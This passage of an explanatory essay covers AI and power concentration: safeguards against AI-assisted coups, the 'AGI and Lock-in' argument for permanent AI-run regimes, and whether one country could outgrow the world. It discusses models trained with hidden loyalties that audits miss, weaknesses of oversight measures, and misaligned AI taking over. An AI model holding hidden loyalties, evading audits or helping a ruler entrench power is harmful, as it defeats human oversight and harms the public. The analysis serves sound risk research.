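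However, the law may be unclear when it matters. A robot at the door of the Assembly would have had minutes to judge whether the declaration was legal. The Constitutional Court took four months to decide that Yoon had misused his power to declare martial law, and Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the Supreme Court did not rule on the declaration until 19 November 2026.

Narrower rules would be easier to apply. The court that sentenced Yoon held that even valid martial law does not allow a president to infringe the Assembly's powers. AI with a firm rule against keeping lawmakers from meeting would have refused the central order that night, whatever it concluded about the rest. But plotters would look for a method the rule did not cover. A rule to follow the law would also do little for people in a dictatorship, where the ruler makes the law.

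Refusals also last only as long as the people in charge of the model want them to. Developers keep versions with few restrictions for their own research, and a leader could demand access to one. Much of the preparation for a coup looks like ordinary lobbying, planning or security testing, so a model may not recognise it from a single conversation. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that companies keep records of how their models are used and review them for suspicious patterns. This would help only if the reviewers did not answer to the person they were investigating.

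They also argue that contracts can limit what officials do, because a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own. But this may achieve little if the government can switch suppliers, as the Pentagon has since done in its dispute with Anthropic. Such terms would be much harder to escape if every leading company insisted on them, or if Congress wrote them into law.

Another proposal is to divide control of military AI, so that no one person can command enough of it to stage a coup. Several senior officers might have to approve any large deployment, and judges could veto it. Suppose each of three officers has a 20% chance of approving an illegal order. If they decide independently, the chance that all three approve is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they are friends whom the president chose for their loyalty, the chance could be close to 20%, or much higher. Yoon's defence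 minister helped him plan martial law, and five senior commanders have gone to prison for their part in it. Requiring several approvals also slows an army down, and generals facing a real attack would want a way round the requirement.

Auditors look for hidden loyalties, meaning aims that a model's developer has not disclosed. Ideally they have access to the model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it, but companies may resist giving outsiders that much access. An auditor with weaker AI than the company may miss what the company's AI has hidden, and a clean result for one model is weak evidence about the next. Audits also don't help when a system's loyalty to the president is written into its public instructions.

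Armies could also buy AI systems from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty or security flaw in one system would not affect the others. This would not help if every supplier had to make its AI obey the president.

A determined leader could remove most of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues think the safeguards would still prevent many attempts, because some people seize power only when they find an easy opportunity. Removing safeguards also takes time and attracts attention. A president who cancelled the audits or replaced the judges would give warning while most soldiers and officials were still human and could act on it.

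## The argument that general AI could make a regime permanent

A regime that depends on human soldiers and technicians can always lose their support. In *AGI and Lock-in*, which they first posted in October 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that a regime run by AGI could avoid this and pursue the same goals for millions of years. They don't predict that anyone will build one, and they note that the same methods could protect democracy or basic rights. They claim only that it would be technically feasible, on three premises:

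- A regime could store its values without loss, however complicated they were.
- AGI could carry out those values competently without drifting away from them.
- A regime that already dominated the world could stop anyone from disrupting it.

AGI, which can do every task as well and as cheaply as a person, could replace soldiers and repair crews without being superintelligent. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in might only become possible some time after AGI exists, because AI with suitably stable values could take longer to develop. But they also think AI well below human level in some areas might be enough. That is plausible, because a regime needs AI that can fight, police, repair machines and check other AI, but could manage without AI that cooks or writes novels.

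They consider the arguments about storage and disruption solid and are less sure about drift. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every possible source of change. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a regime could achieve that by forbidding all progress.

### Storing values without loss

Writing preserves only part of what people think, and nobody can ask those who wrote the Bible about technologies they never saw. A ruler with AGI could preserve much more by storing an AI that had spent years learning the ruler's views on difficult cases, as long as the stored file survived.

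Computer memory occasionally flips a bit, a single 0 or 1. In reply to a reader's question about Forethought's paper, one of its authors calculated how well extra copies would protect a file. The calculation assumes each bit has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping per day, roughly the rate for ordinary working memory. The computer stores every bit several times and resets all the copies to the majority value once a day. With three copies, an error lasts only if two of them flip on the same day. The chance of this is about 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)². The table shows the result for a petabyte, or a million gigabytes.

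| Copies of each bit | Daily chance of a lasting error in one bit | Lasting errors in a petabyte after a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | Nearly every bit has flipped at least once |
| 3 | 7 × 10⁻²² | About 2 million |
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻³² | 0.0001 |

With five copies, the whole file has a 99.99% chance of surviving intact. The regime could keep five copies at each of five distant sites to protect against fires and earthquakes. If each site had a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day and engineers restored it within a day, the chance of all five failing together at some point in a billion years would be about 0.04%. This takes 25 times the original storage, which would be a burden for all of a civilisation's data but manageable for a few crucial files.

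The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that somebody keeps replacing the hardware. Copying protects a regime's values from accidents, but a war could destroy all five sites in a day, and a saboteur with enough access could alter every copy.

### Keeping AI loyal as it learns

An AI that runs a country has to learn about new events, and learning might change its goals, as it can change people's. To prevent this, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a regime start up a fresh copy of the original AI for each important decision and tell it only what it needs to know. Several copies could receive the evidence in different orders, in case the order affected their judgement. AI doing long research projects would need approval from copies that had spent less time on the subject, whose goals were therefore less likely to have changed. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's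 *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares consulting the original AI to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

Majority votes among copies of an AI would remove most random drift, but not errors that all the copies share. Suppose each copy has an independent 5% chance of making a decision that the original would have rejected. A majority of five copies would make such a decision only about 0.1% of the time. But if 1% of cases involve an argument that misleads every copy, the vote will be wrong in at least 1% of cases, however many copies take part.

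A reader of the paper pointed out that AI might find a convincing but mistaken argument that exploits a flaw all its copies share, and the whole civilisation would then adopt the mistake. The author who replied broadly agreed that this is an open question for any civilisation that keeps thinking about its values. A very cautious regime could forbid its AI to do philosophy, but the reader noted that new technology often raises philosophical questions, so the regime might have to stop technological progress too.

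In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson raises a broader doubt by pointing out that firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely and still change their values. Software doesn't age either, but it stops working well as the systems around it change. Resetting an AI to a stored copy answers part of this objection, because the copy stays the same while a company's founders leave. But an AI from 2040 might not understand the weapons of 2140. A regime could rely on old copies only if it had no rivals, or had forced its rivals to stop advancing too.

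### Which exits would close

The table applies the argument to the routes by which concentrated rule has ended in the past.

| Route | What would close it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat from abroad | No outside power is strong enough to attack | The regime dominates the world, or defence is far easier than attack |
| Death and succession | AI that does not age, or much longer human lives | The AI or the ruler keeps the same goals |
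| Social and technical change | The regime controls new technology or halts progress | The regime dominates the world |
| Defection by insiders | AI replaces officers, officials and technicians | The AI is loyal, and nobody else can take control of it |
| Mass uprising | AI supplies the surveillance and the force | The AI is loyal, and the regime does not need people's work |
| Electoral defeat | The regime stops holding fair elections | The rulers choose to do so |

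Finnveden and colleagues note that a regime able to defeat any revolt could still let its people change the system by voting. Recovery would then depend on what the rulers wanted.

MacAskill imagines Stalin able to live forever as a digital mind and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. This might prevent both succession crises and coups, but Finnveden and colleagues warn that copies of a person could come into conflict, because each would pursue its own happiness. Copies of Stalin might be especially bad at sharing power, so a ruler would be safer with AI designed to serve the ruler rather than itself.

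The same AI could watch the population. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with at least as much computing power as a human brain probably uses. At that price, assigning an AI to watch each of 8 billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times world economic output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so ten years later the same surveillance might cost between $2 trillion and $117 trillion a year. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant regime could manage with much less surveillance, because it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, organising a rival power or escaping into space.

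World dominance also makes the other premises easier to satisfy. A regime without rivals could ban any AI better than its own, use slow and heavily checked systems, and stop progress whenever new ideas threatened its values. If it had rivals, it would have to keep improving its AI, and each improvement would risk changing the AI's goals.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country might reach that position without conquering anyone. Davidson explores this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an article that Davidson calls speculative. At present an economy can use its output to build more machines, but it can't quickly produce more workers. Once AI and robots can do all the work, it could do both, and growth might speed up as the economy got larger. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to output, which gives

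*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*).

Here *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time in years and *k* sets the speed of growth. Suppose the leading country produces 60 units a year and all other countries together produce 40. If *k* is 0.001, their outputs initially grow at 6% and 4% a year.

| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
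| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives infinite output two months later, so it can't describe a real economy for long. But it shows how a moderate lead could become overwhelming before growth hit physical limits. If both economies grew at the same steady rate, the leader's share would stay at 60%.

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that it would. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI's contribution rivals that of human researchers, a century of technological progress might take less than a decade, though fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments would speed up less.

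Faster growth alone would not be enough. Countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc, and the United States produces only about a quarter of the world's output, so the rest of the world could outgrow it. A country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the others. Davidson thinks a lead in AI might raise the US share above half, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

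Davidson takes most seriously the objection that other countries would copy the leader, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it used American training techniques for its R1 model. The leader's own companies would help them, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States and American AI companies could earn a great deal by telling foreign factories how to build robots. To prevent this, the government would have to block profitable sales and accept slower growth for a time. Davidson thinks a US-led bloc might do this to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also do it, especially if obedient AI ran the economy for it.

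An economic lead might still be temporary, because other countries would catch up once the leader ran out of new technology to discover. But less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If the leader used its advantage to claim most of the solar system's energy and materials, it could stay ahead even after other countries had matched its technology.

A single company would find all this harder. Davidson imagines one with $1 trillion of factories and machines and a nine-month lead in AI, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the rest of the world before its lead ended, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimated that soon after AGI, doubling would take about a year, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion. Davidson later judged faster doubling more plausible, because AI would keep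 improving after it reached human level, but still thought the company would probably fail.

### How long would a lead have to last?

In an online discussion of the article *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one of the people who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* argued that a six-month lead could be enough even for a small country. If AI made progress 100 times faster, six months would bring 50 years of ordinary progress. Foreign engineers working at human speed would still be taking the leader's robots apart when those robots became obsolete.

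Davidson agreed that this could happen if nobody else had comparable AI, but said that countries with good AI could also copy faster. Some foreign companies would have a strong bargaining position too. ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, could refuse a bad offer, wait six months and sell to whoever came second. The two sides mostly disagreed about how far others would be behind the leader and how quickly robots and factories could multiply. Past growth rates can't settle either question, because no economy has ever run on AI labour.

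Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whose comments Davidson posted in the same discussion, objected that wealth isn't the same as control. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't dominate either because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted that the article should have dealt with this. But a country with such a large economic lead would also gain a technological one, which might eventually let it destroy or block an enemy's weapons. The argument for world dominance therefore depends on military breakthroughs as well as fast growth.

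### Several powers with similar AI

In the comments on *AGI and Lock-in*, one of its authors conceded that in practice, competition between several powers could prevent lock-in. But it might not do so forever, because the rivals could set up a joint institution and have AGI enforce its rules, or each could stabilise its own regime.

MacAskill suggests that two countries could sign a treaty and build loyalty to it into all their military and police AI, as long as each could verify what the other had built. He also suggests that if defending territory became much easier than attacking it, every regime might keep what it had indefinitely. Nuclear weapons already have some of this effect, as in North Korea.

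Even with stable borders, a regime with neighbours can't halt progress everywhere, and its people may learn from those neighbours or flee to them. It also has to keep updating its AI to match theirs, which brings back the problem of drift. So a world of several AI-run dictatorships could last a very long time, but the argument that it would be permanent is weaker than it is for a single world regime.

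### Who would control the AI?

Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of this alignment problem. The AI would not have to be smarter than people, and its values could differ slightly from the ruler's. A dominant regime could also spend decades testing the AI without worrying about being overtaken by less careful competitors.

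The regime would gain that last advantage only after it had won. To outgrow the rest of the world, it would probably have to use its most capable AI as fast as possible, before it had time for such tests. If the AI turned out to have other goals, the ruler would lose power, but the public would not get it back. Finnveden and colleagues think the misaligned AI would more likely end up ruling the world.

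Loyal AI creates another problem when several people control it. Suppose ten people seize power together and must agree on the instructions that AI will enforce forever. Anyone who loses the argument over the wording can never reopen it, so each has a strong reason to take sole control before the instructions become final. Davidson describes similar instability within a trading bloc. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25.

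Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI could solve this problem by enforcing a compromise that no member can break. This might work once the AI was running, but the members would first have to trust the people who trained it, and one of them could cheat very effectively by having it trained with a hidden loyalty. The dictators Svolik studied faced much the same difficulty with their allies. With AI, the struggle between members might be brief, and it might be outsiders' last chance to exploit a split in the group.

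### From feasible to likely

MacAskill goes further than *AGI and Lock-in* and argues that events this century are fairly likely to have effects that last as long as civilisation does. Rulers have often tried to entrench themselves, and longer lives would give them more to gain from it. The upheaval after AGI would also give them reasons to build surveillance systems and other controls that could later keep them in power.

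A regime that starts with only temporary control could become permanent by extending its rule in stages. MacAskill describes a world government that can expect to stay in power for ten years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then uses those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

Lengthening the periods isn't enough to make such a regime permanent. Suppose each period is twice as long as the one before, and the regime has a 10% chance of losing power in each. It has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, which is longer than any government in history has lasted, but it will eventually fall. If the risk instead halves from one period to the next, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling. MacAskill's argument therefore works only if rulers find and remove threats faster than new ones appear.

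The argument also assumes that power becomes concentrated to begin with, and 80,000 Hours lists reasons why it might stay distributed:

- AI may never become good enough at persuasion or research to give its owners a decisive advantage.
- AI that improves AI may produce only a short burst of progress, so that competitors catch up.
- Voters, courts, the media and most of today's powerful people would lose from extreme concentration and may act in time to stop it.
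- Fear of misaligned AI may discourage both its widespread use and attempts to seize power with it.

Current conditions partly support this view. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of world income and no company earns even 1%. The leading AI companies still compete closely. But today's distribution of power developed while rulers and companies needed human workers, so it is weaker evidence about a world where they no longer need them.

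The cost of AI, by contrast, favours concentration. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, points out that computers became smaller and more widely distributed after the 1970s, whereas AI systems are getting bigger and need ever larger data centres. If only a few organisations can afford the best systems, they may capture most of the economic value. The essay warns that power could, by default, become concentrated in a few organisations or in AI itself.

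The forum post *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* puts the chance that current trends lead to stable autocracy by default above 50%, and its simulation suggests that the time to intervene runs out around 2027. This figure is not directly comparable to Caplan's 5% estimate, which was for a world totalitarian government that lasts at least a thousand years. The post's estimate depends on AI displacing workers quickly, which American data on working hours do not yet show.

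The gap between the leading AI developers would be a better guide than either number. If the leader's advantage kept growing even though others could buy its products and hire its staff, copying would no longer be an effective check. A single developer or country would find it much harder to outgrow the rest if rivals kept catching up within months even as AI did a growing share of the research.
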